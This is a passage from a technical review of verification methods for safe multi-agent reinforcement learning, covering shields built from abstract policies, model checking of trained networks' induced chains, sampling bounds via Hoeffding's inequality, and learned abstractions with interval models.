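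"Unsafe" here means that an agent violated the abstract policy, for example by entering the wrong room, not that a camera detected it. Much of the 61% is probably due to deliberate exploration. The agents begin by acting entirely at random, and if the published decay rate applies once per episode, the share of random actions falls to its minimum of 10% only after about 19,000 of the 20,000 episodes.

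Plain deep Q-learning, with neither a shield nor an abstract policy, also met the three safety limits. El Mqirmi and colleagues say this is because the agents did not try to collect all the flags. Agent 2 never reached the goal. Meeting the limits in a 1,000-step test therefore does not distinguish their method from plain deep Q-learning.

The constraints have no step bound, though, which gives a stricter comparison. An agent that is still moving after 1,000 steps might be captured later. In the worst case, every unfinished run would end in capture, and the capture probability would be one minus the probability of reaching the goal:

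| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Trained with the shield | 0.014 | 0.127 | 0.126 |
| Trained without the shield | 0.081 | 0.163 | 0.145 |
| Plain deep Q-learning | 0.294 | 1 | 0.083 |

Both teams that learned the abstract policy stay within the limits even in this worst case. The tests do not show this for plain deep Q-learning, because agents 1 and 2 might exceed their limits if they kept going.

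### A theorem about all policies and a check of one

Theorem 3.5 uses the standard meaning of PCTL, in which a bound must hold under every policy. Its proof explicitly treats a formula as false if a single policy violates the bound. But Storm checked the constraints after El Mqirmi and colleagues had fixed one joint policy in the abstract game.

The individual capture limits are false in the concrete game if they are read as statements about all policies. Agents that act at random without a shield are captured with probabilities between 0.46 and 0.52, which violates every limit. If the abstract game is bisimilar to the concrete one, the theorem implies that the limits are false there too. The theorem does not imply that a policy that meets the limits in the abstract game has a safe counterpart among the trained networks.

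The theorem could still apply to a smaller pair of games. The abstract game would be the Markov chain that the chosen policy induces, and the concrete game would be what remains after the shield has removed all forbidden actions. If these two were stutter bisimilar, every policy the shield permits would have exactly the verified probabilities. El Mqirmi and colleagues state that the shield has to keep the probabilities of reaching the target classes unchanged. If it had kept them at their values in the safe game, agent 2 would have had to pass every camera in direct view, and its measured capture rate would have been close to 0.297 instead of 0.118.

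The shield also cannot make an agent move, because it only blocks actions. In the concrete game an agent may stand still forever, while the chosen abstract policy always continues to the goal or to a capture, so the restricted games are not bisimilar. Standing still does not increase the risk from the cameras, so upper bounds on the probability of capture can still transfer to the concrete game. However, because the shield permits a policy that never reaches the goal, a lower bound on the probability of reaching it cannot transfer.

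The performance requirements are therefore not guaranteed, even for agents that complete the plan. In the optimal game, the agents pass every camera at the best spot, so its figure of 0.8835 for agent 2 is roughly the highest value a trained agent can achieve while following the policy. If it passed the cameras in direct view, agent 2 would reach the goal with probability 0.703, below the required 0.8. The agents met this requirement in the tests because they had learned to pass the cameras while hidden.

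### Two abstract games with different probabilities

Stutter bisimilarity is transitive. If the safe game and the optimal game were both bisimilar to the concrete game, they would be bisimilar to each other and satisfy the same formulas. The doorway between hall B and room B shows that they don't. Assume that the camera can catch an agent only as it passes through the door, and consider two quantities that weak PCTL can express with "until":

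| Highest probability, starting in hall B | Safe game | Optimal game | Concrete game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured before reaching any other room | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Reaching room B without going elsewhere first | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the concrete game, the agent can choose either the worst or the best spot in the doorway, so the concrete game has the same risk of capture as the safe game and the same chance of success as the optimal game. Each abstract game differs from the concrete game in one row, so neither is bisimilar to it.

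El Mqirmi and colleagues' refinement algorithm should not produce either of these games. Applied to the concrete game, it would have to keep a separate option for each of the three views, because no mixture of options with a detection probability of 0.15 matches one with 0.05. In the experiment, the room layout and the highest and lowest detection probabilities were enough to build both abstract games, which is convenient because the full game is so large. But Theorem 3.5 does not connect games built this way to the concrete one.

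The safety result must therefore rest on a different argument, namely that passing a camera in direct view is the worst that can happen, so the concrete agents are captured no more often than the abstract ones. This is correct for one agent on a fixed route, but it can fail for a team because one agent's route may depend on what happens to another.

Suppose agent 3 first passes the camera at room B, and agent 2 passes the camera at room E only if agent 3 has got through. If both pass in direct view, agent 2 is captured with probability 0.85 × 0.21 ≈ 0.179. If agent 3 passes hidden and agent 2 does not, the probability rises to 0.95 × 0.21 ≈ 0.200, because agent 3 gets through more often and so agent 2 takes the risk more often. With a limit of 0.19, the safe game would satisfy the constraint, but the concrete agents could violate it.

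The published figures show that the agents' routes depend on each other. In the optimal game, agent 1 always reaches the goal, agent 2 does so with probability 0.8835, agent 3 with probability 0.9422, and all three with probability 0.8393. Agent 3 therefore succeeds with probability 0.8393 / 0.8835 ≈ 0.95 if agent 2 succeeds, and (0.9422 − 0.8393) / 0.1165 ≈ 0.88 if agent 2 is captured, probably because it then has to pass an additional camera. This dependence does not undermine the worst-case argument, since a higher detection probability for agent 2 also raises the risk for agent 3.

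A small change to the method would give a sound bound for any abstract policy. The designer would fix the rooms each agent visits but leave the view at each doorway unspecified, and the model checker would choose the views that make capture most likely. The resulting model simulates the shielded concrete game, so its maximum probability of capture is an upper bound for every policy that the shield permits, including a half-trained or random one. Storm can already compute such maxima.

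El Mqirmi and colleagues report a capture probability of 0.297 for Agent 2 in direct view, which is hard to reconcile with its success probability of 0.8835. The success probability equals 0.95 × 0.93, which suggests that the agent goes past one camera with a detection probability of 0.05 and one with 0.07. In direct view, the same two cameras would capture it with probability 1 − 0.85 × 0.79 ≈ 0.329, which is above the limit of 0.3. Agent 2 may have a more complicated route that happens to give the same product, but the paper does not include the abstract policy, so readers cannot check. If 0.329 is correct, the only policy that passed did not meet its safety constraints in the safe game. The trained agents' capture rates would be unaffected.

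### A gap in the proof of the theorem

The proof of Theorem 3.5 relies on Lemma A.2. According to this lemma, for every policy in one game and every path that can occur under it, the other game has some policy under which a bisimilar path is equally likely. The matching policy may differ from path to path, but the proof requires a single policy that matches all paths at once, because the probability of capture is a sum over many paths.

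A small example shows why this matters. An agent chooses between actions with the following results:

| Action | Caught by camera 1 | Caught by camera 2 | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| M | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

One game offers all three actions and the other offers only A and B. El Mqirmi and colleagues use deterministic policies, under which every outcome that can occur has probability 0.5, so each path in one game has an equally likely counterpart in the other, as the lemma requires. But the agent is certain to be caught under M, while its risk in the second game never exceeds 0.5, so matching single paths is not enough to preserve a bound on capture.

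These two games are not bisimilar, because no option in the second game matches M. The example therefore refutes the step from the lemma to the theorem, but not the theorem itself. The proof can probably be repaired. Stutter bisimulation by definition matches the probabilities of all classes together, so one can build a single matching policy step by step, as in the proof for exact bisimulation. That policy may need memory and randomness, and the policies of El Mqirmi and colleagues have neither. However, for an "until" without a step bound, deterministic policies without memory attain both the highest and the lowest probability, so the restriction to such policies should not change whether a formula is true.

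The proof also includes a case for expected rewards, but the definition of the bisimulation does not compare rewards, so two bisimilar games could give different rewards for the same behaviour. The experiment avoids this problem because the team's score depends only on the flags collected and the agents at the goal, and the labels record both.

### What the agents did after losing a teammate

With the shield off, nothing forces the networks to follow the abstract policy. El Mqirmi and colleagues do not report how often the networks depart from it in the tests, but the published probabilities give a lower limit.

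Under the abstract policy, every agent eventually reaches the goal or is captured. The trained agents sometimes did neither within the 1,000-step limit. This happened in about 7.4% of runs for agent 3 (1 − 0.0523 − 0.8739), 1.4% for agent 1 and 0.8% for agent 2. Unless 1,000 steps are too few to carry out the plan, agent 3 departed from the abstract policy in at least 7.4% of runs. The share may be higher, because an agent can enter a forbidden room and still reach the goal.

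These departures are unevenly spread over the runs. All three agents reached the goal in 83.8% of the runs and agent 3 did so in 87.4%, so agent 3 reached it without agent 2 in at most 3.6%. Agent 2 failed in 12.7% of the runs, so agent 3 succeeded in at most 28% of those, compared with 88% under the abstract policy. Agent 3 had learned its normal route well, but usually did not finish once agent 2 was gone.

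El Mqirmi and colleagues plausibly suggest that captures were too rare in training for the remaining agents to learn what to do next. The same behaviour may explain why agent 3 was captured slightly less often (0.052) than if it had followed the abstract policy and always passed hidden (0.058), since an agent that stops does not pass the additional camera.

Stopping is safe in this building. It might not be safe for two robots at a crossing or for an aircraft, and then the same 7.4% could be the main source of risk. The average deviation from the verified policy hides this problem because it gives little weight to rare situations. Those situations often follow an accident, when a second accident may be more likely.

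Removing the shield adds a risk that did not exist in training. While the shield was on, a forbidden action left the agent where it was, so the network never learned what to do on the far side of a forbidden door. In the tests, the same action takes the agent through the door. A designer could measure how often this happens by using the shield to record forbidden actions during the tests without blocking them.

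### What one building can show

The experiment shows by example that deep Q-learning can work with a shield derived from an abstract policy, and that the agents can still perform well after the shield is removed. Five training runs in one simulator cannot show how often the method would work elsewhere, and the building has several features that make the task easier than most.

The risks are concentrated at four doorways, so the rooms are an obvious choice of abstract states. The simulator uses exactly the detection probabilities in the abstract games, so the experiment does not test what happens when a designer has to estimate them. The agents also share a goal. El Mqirmi and colleagues list competitive and mixed-interest games as future work.

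The agents endanger each other very little. If captures under random actions were independent, the probability that all three agents are captured would be 0.485 × 0.460 × 0.519 ≈ 0.116, and the measured value is 0.115. Each agent risks capture through its own movements, and the others affect it mainly through the plan. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which danger comes from the agents' joint actions, such as two robots that collide only if both move.

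Later work has tested the approach in other buildings. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, Riley (2022) used neural networks to train three agents to collect flags in nine rooms. The verified plan collects seven flags with a cumulative detection risk of at most 0.3. In five training runs, the agents learned to collect all seven and never exceeded this limit. The thesis also describes a team of robots with different abilities, in which one with better radiation protection takes over most of the contaminated areas.

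Riley treats errors in the abstract model as the main weakness, because the guarantees hold only if the model is accurate. Two extensions address such errors. In the first, a designer corrects the model and verifies a new plan, and the agents keep what they learned in the parts of the building where the old and new plans agree. In the second, the agents watch for changes while they learn, and the method updates the plan. The agents must therefore be able to recognise a new danger. Both extensions shorten retraining after the designer or the agents notice an error, but they do not limit the harm before then.

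Belardinelli, who co-wrote the 2021 study, returned to shields for teams in 2026, in work on contracts co-written with Adalat and Hamel-de le Court. Those shields stay on after training, so the guarantee does not depend on whether the networks have learned to act safely.

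## Checking the trained policy itself: model checking and sampling

In the flag-collection experiment, Storm checked an abstract policy, and the networks that El Mqirmi and colleagues tested departed from it in at least 7.4% of runs. A designer can avoid this gap by examining the trained networks directly, either by model checking the Markov chain they induce or by running them many times and counting the accidents. The deviation then no longer matters, but the result still depends on the model or simulator in which the networks run.

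### Model checking the induced chain

Gross builds the induced chain for teams whose agents take turns. The user supplies the game in the language of the model checker PRISM, and the tool constructs the chain from the initial state:

1. Read from the current state whose turn it is, and query that agent's network for an action.
2. Add every state to which this action can lead, with its probability.
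3. Repeat both steps for each new state until no more appear.

Storm then computes the probability of the property in the finished chain. This chain excludes states that the team can reach only through actions its networks never choose.

In one of the test games, three agents collect coins on a 4 × 4 grid and can attack their neighbours. A collision ends the game. After 10,000 training episodes, the agents eventually collide with probability 0.36. One cannot tell this from their rewards, which count coins and rounds survived. The chain has 199 states, and the check took 47 seconds.

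The savings are largest when the full game offers many choices. The table compares the induced chain with the full model for the end of a Pokémon battle and for a betting game in which each agent repeatedly picks one of two slot machines:

| Game | Full model | Induced chain |
|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, 20 hit points left | 31.5 million states, out of memory | 6,720 states, 401 seconds |
| Betting, 23 agents | 100.7 million states, the largest that fitted | not listed |
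| Betting, 25 agents | out of memory | 50 states, 5 seconds |
| Betting, 100 agents | out of memory | 100 states, 296 seconds |

However, a check of the full model covers all policies, while a check of the induced chain covers only one.

The chain can still become too large. For a complete Pokémon battle, the tool had not finished after 24 hours. In the betting game, the bottleneck was querying the networks, and Gross found that the time this took grew exponentially with the number of agents.

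The chains are also small because Gross treats every policy as deterministic. If a network outputs probabilities, the tool uses only the most likely action. This is exact if the agents also always take their most likely action in operation, but otherwise it can miss most of the risk. Suppose robot 1 always goes and robot 2's network goes with probability 0.49. The tool would treat robot 2 as always yielding and report a risk of 0.049 over five crossings, when the true risk is 0.243. A sound check would include every action with its probability, which adds states to the chain. If the agents move at the same time, it would also have to include every possible joint action.

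The networks must choose their actions from the current state alone. A language-model agent that rereads its whole conversation before acting does not meet this requirement, because it may act differently in the same game state after different histories. The chain would need a separate state for each history, so the number of states could grow with every step.

This method removes the error that arises when the trained policy differs from the verified one, but not the error in the model. It also requires the concrete game, because a network that takes positions and speeds as input cannot run on an abstract state called "clear". If the policy is retrained, the chain must be built again. If the environment changes, the designer can correct the PRISM model and check the same networks again.

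### Estimating the risk from test runs

Often the only description of the concrete game is a simulator. The designer can then stop training, run n independent episodes and record the fraction p̂ that end in a collision. An inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that this fraction is far from the true probability p:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

For a confidence of 1 − α, the right-hand side must be at most α. Solving for n gives

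n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

With an error of ε = 0.01 and a confidence of 95%, this is 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 episodes. Raising the confidence to 99.9% only about doubles the number, but halving the error quadruples it. The number of episodes does not depend on the number of states, agents or network weights. The agents may also randomise, remember earlier steps or share a random seed, because the test runs the whole team as it is.

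In the flag-collection experiment, the measured capture rate for agent 2 was 0.118. If this is the rate for one trained team over 10,000 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval from 0.104 to 0.132. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution, is narrower, from about 0.112 to 0.1245. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) uses this interval for a related purpose. Both intervals are far below the limit of 0.3. They apply only to capture within the 1,000 steps of a test episode and only to the team that produced the data, because another training run produces a different team whose risk may differ.

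Testing several properties takes more episodes. For the estimates behind all four capture limits to be within 0.01 with 95% confidence, each estimate needs 98.75% confidence, which raises the number of episodes to about 25,400.

Small margins and rare accidents take many more episodes to check. The go/yield policy meets the bound of 0.05 with a margin of about 0.001, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.9 million episodes for an error that small. If n episodes contain no accident, the risk is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the risk is below one in a million therefore takes about three million episodes without an accident.

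Nested PCTL formulas are even harder to check by sampling. To test whether the robots are likely to enter a state with a risk above 0.05, the designer must know the risk in each state the robots visit, so the simulator would have to restart many times from each of those states.

The result holds only for the conditions in the simulator. Suppose the designer tests the go/yield policy on a dry floor, where the collision probability is 0.005 per crossing. The tests will give a risk of about 0.025 over five crossings. On a wet floor the risk is 0.141, but more dry runs would only narrow the interval around 0.025. If the designer knows that the real transition probabilities differ from the simulated ones by at most ε per step, the additional error over k steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, but the test does not provide ε.

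Retraining a team and choosing between trained teams both require new test episodes. A designer who tests twenty teams and keeps the one with the lowest measured risk will tend to pick a team that was lucky in its test, and should test it again on new episodes.

### Learning an abstraction from the policy's own runs

A test answers one question at a time, while a model can answer many. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, therefore learn a small model from runs of a trained policy and measure how accurate it is. Their method produces three things:

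- an encoder φ, which assigns each concrete state s to one of finitely many abstract states φ(s) with the same labels;
- an abstract MDP with transition probabilities P̄ and rewards R̄;
- a simplified copy of the policy, called the distilled policy, which chooses its actions from the abstract state.

A variational autoencoder learns all three. This is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it.

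Two losses measure the model's accuracy:

L_P = E[ D( φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a) ) ],

L_R = E[ | R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a) | ].

Here φP(· | s, a) is the true distribution of the next abstract state after action a in state s, and D is the total variation distance. L_P averages this distance over the states and actions that the distilled policy visits in the long run, so it is an average version of the ε in an ε-bisimulation, as the average deviation is for policies.

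The transition loss limits the average bisimilarity distance d between a concrete state and its abstract state when both models follow the distilled policy:

E[ d(s, φ(s)) ] ≤ γ · L_P / (1 − γ).

This distance is discounted, so a difference in labels after t steps is weighted by γᵗ. The bound follows from running the concrete and abstract models together, as in the proofs for ε-bisimulation. If the starting state follows the long-run distribution, so does every later state. The probability that the two runs first separate at any given step is therefore at most L_P. Adding γ · L_P + γ² · L_P + … gives the bound.

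To compute L_P exactly, the designer would need the true transition probabilities. The method instead records T transitions and computes

L̂_P = (1/T) · Σ [ 1 − P̄(φ(sₜ₊₁) | φ(sₜ), aₜ) ].

This estimates an upper limit on L_P. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of that limit with probability at least 1 − δ if T is at least ln(4/δ) / (2ε²). The experiments use ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which requires about 33,400 transitions. The inequality assumes independent samples, but consecutive steps of one run are usually dependent, so a single run may need more transitions.

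The estimate also counts randomness as error. Suppose the abstract model is exactly right and the next state is one of two, each with probability 1/2. The true loss is 0, but the model gives every observed transition a probability of 1/2, so the estimate is 0.5.

### What the measured losses guarantee

In tests on five standard control tasks, the estimated transition losses were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues wrote that these values limit the bisimilarity distance, but their inequality multiplies the loss by γ/(1 − γ), which is greater than 1 when γ is above 1/2.

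Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, improved the training. The earlier method minimised a substitute for the losses, and it needed special measures to stop the encoder from assigning almost everything to one abstract state. The new method minimises the losses themselves, together with a distance between the runs of the original and the distilled policy. It learns up to ten times faster. The table shows the results with γ = 0.99. The fourth column applies the bound to the measured losses:

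| Task | Abstract states | Upper limit on L_P | Resulting bound on the distance | Discounted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 512 | 0.400 | 40 | 0.032 |
| Mountain car | 1,024 | 0.382 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64 | 0.002 |
| Lunar lander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53 | 0.035 |

These bounds are all at least 1, and the distance is never greater than 1, so they don't limit the error in the failure probabilities. A bound of 0.05 would require a transition loss of about 0.0005. The abstractions may be much more accurate than the bounds imply, because the estimates include genuine randomness, but we can't establish this from the measurements.

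Discounting also makes failure probabilities look smaller. With γ = 0.99 per crossing, the go/yield policy's probability of an eventual collision is 0.50 instead of 1. If the discounted probability is V, the risk within k steps is at most V/γᵏ, which is about 5% above V for 5 steps but nearly three times V for 100 steps.

The guarantee applies to the distilled policy, so the designer has to deploy that policy instead of the original network. In the five tasks, the distilled policy eventually earned about as much reward as the original. Delgrange and colleagues found distillation laborious for policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those in robotics simulations.

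If the loss is small enough, this approach would account for both the abstraction error and the change from the original policy to the distilled one. All five tasks have a single agent, and the 2021 paper names multi-agent systems as future work. A team would face an additional problem because the distilled policy chooses actions based on the abstract state of the whole game, which separate agents may not be able to observe.

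### Composing policies room by room

*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a building with many rooms. For each room and each exit, an agent learns to reach that exit safely. It learns the policy and the abstraction at the same time, so there is no separate distillation. A planner then uses the success probabilities from the abstract models to choose an exit in each room. The planner has to store which door the agent entered through, because the safe exits may depend on it.

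The earlier bound is an average over all states, but the planner needs the error at the start of an episode. If episodes last H steps on average, including the reset, a fraction 1/H of all steps are resets. The error there can be at most H times the average, which leads to the bound

L_P · H / (1 − γ).

With H = 100 and γ = 0.99, keeping the error to 0.05 requires a loss of at most 0.000005. For an event that is decided before the episode ends, running the two models together gives a tighter bound. The runs can diverge only during the episode, so the error is at most L_P · H, and a loss of 0.0005 is enough to keep it to 0.05. This bound has the same form as the bound ε · E(N) for long-run properties, but uses an average error instead of the largest one.

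The sampling guarantee also becomes computationally demanding. At γ = 0.99, the theorem requires about 150 million steps to estimate the average error in the discounted probabilities to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

In a grid world with moving obstacles, ordinary deep Q-learning never found a way to the distant goal. The planner, using its room policies, succeeded with high probability, and the observed success rates were close to the predicted ones. The obstacles act as adversaries, but they are part of the environment, so only one agent is learning.

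Because each room has its own policy, the designer needs only a new plan for a building with the same rooms in a different order. But a room policy's success still depends on where the agent enters the room, which can change with the plan. Delgrange and colleagues handle this by estimating the entry points under a random planner.

### How another round of training affects a learned model

The transition loss is an average over one policy's runs, so it can become meaningless when the policy changes. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

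The first problem is that the model may be completely wrong about places the old policy almost never visits, because they contribute almost nothing to the loss. In the paper's example, the learned model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where every action actually gives a negative reward, so a new policy that relies on the model goes straight to that region.

The second concerns merged states. Suppose an agent is in state s₃ with probability ε and in s₂ otherwise, and the encoder merges the two. The old policy almost always takes an action with nearly the same value in both, so the merger seems justified. A second action earns 2 in s₂ and −2/ε in s₃. If the agent explores this action occasionally, it will mostly receive the reward of 2. If it then always takes the second action, it earns 2(1 − ε) − 2 = −2ε on average. The new policy makes the two states very different, although they were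 nearly equivalent under the old one.

Delgrange and colleagues limit each update to prevent both problems. For a constant C between 1 and 2, the new probability of every action must be at least 2 − C times and at most C times the old one. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the expected reward then never falls from one update to the next and converges to the best possible value. They also show that the learned model stays accurate if its losses are small and the updates stay within the limit. Their algorithm matched or outperformed standard methods on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

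These theorems are about reward, but the same limit also bounds the increase in safety risk. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. An update changes only the action probabilities, each by a factor of at most C, so the probability of any event within k steps can rise by a factor of at most Cᵏ. Suppose robot 1 always goes, robot 2 goes with probability 0.1, and the risk over five crossings is 0.091. After one update with C = 1.1, the risk is at most 1.1⁵ · 0.091 ≈ 0.147, while the policy-deviation bound is 0.318.

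This limit keeps small risks small over short horizons, but over 100 steps the factor is almost 14,000. The factor also grows with each update, and if n agents update at once, it is Cⁿ per step. After more than a few updates, testing the new policy directly is better.

### Interval models from data

A designer can also use data to estimate an interval MDP, which has a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. For example, a log of 10,000 crossings under the go/yield policy with 100 collisions gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 0.008 to 0.012, which is too wide to prove the bound of 0.05.

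Nazeri and colleagues use such intervals to design controllers for systems with continuous states. The next state is an unknown smooth function of the current state and the control input, plus random noise. The designer needs samples of both parts and a limit on how fast the function can change. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into cells, each of which becomes an abstract state.
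2. For each cell, use the samples to find the target areas that the controller can reach from every point of the cell, apart from the noise. Each target area becomes an abstract action.
3. Shift the whole target area by each noise sample. For every cell, count how often the shifted area lies entirely inside it and how often it at least touches it. The first count gives a lower limit on the transition probability and the second an upper limit.
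4. Compute the controller with the best worst-case probability of reaching the goal safely.

If all the intervals are correct, an alternating simulation guarantees that the concrete controller succeeds at least as often as the worst case in the abstract model. If each of m intervals is wrong with probability at most β, the chance that any is wrong is at most mβ. For an overall confidence of 95% with 450,000 transitions, β must be about one in nine million. With 10,000 samples per estimate, this roughly doubles the error given by Hoeffding's inequality, from 0.014 for a single transition at 95% confidence to 0.029 for all 450,000 at once.

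The amount of data has a large effect on the guaranteed probability of success:

| System | Abstract states | Transitions | Guarantee from 1,000 samples | Guarantee from 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 322 | 108,193 | 0.343 | 0.761 |
| Oscillator | 1,602 | 669,727 | 0.225 | 0.471 |
| Parking a car | 1,602 | 452,574 | 0.016 | 0.572 |

Building the larger models took between 10 and 55 minutes. All three systems have only two state variables and one controller, and Nazeri and colleagues note that the method works only for a small number of variables. The method also assumes that the noise has the same distribution in every state, so the same 10,000 samples can be used for every transition. If the noise depended on the state, each cell would need its own samples.

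The guarantee covers errors in the estimated model, but only for the controller that the method computes. To cover a trained team, a designer could fix the networks, build the chain they induce with intervals in place of exact probabilities, and compute the worst case. The result would still hold if the environment changed, even from one step to the next, as long as the true probabilities stayed inside the intervals. A larger change, such as a newly wet floor, would require new data.

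Retraining the team would not invalidate the intervals, because they describe what each action does, not how often the agents choose it. If the new policy took actions with few samples, the intervals for those actions would be wide and the guarantee would be weaker. A learned model with a single value for each probability could instead give a wrong guarantee.
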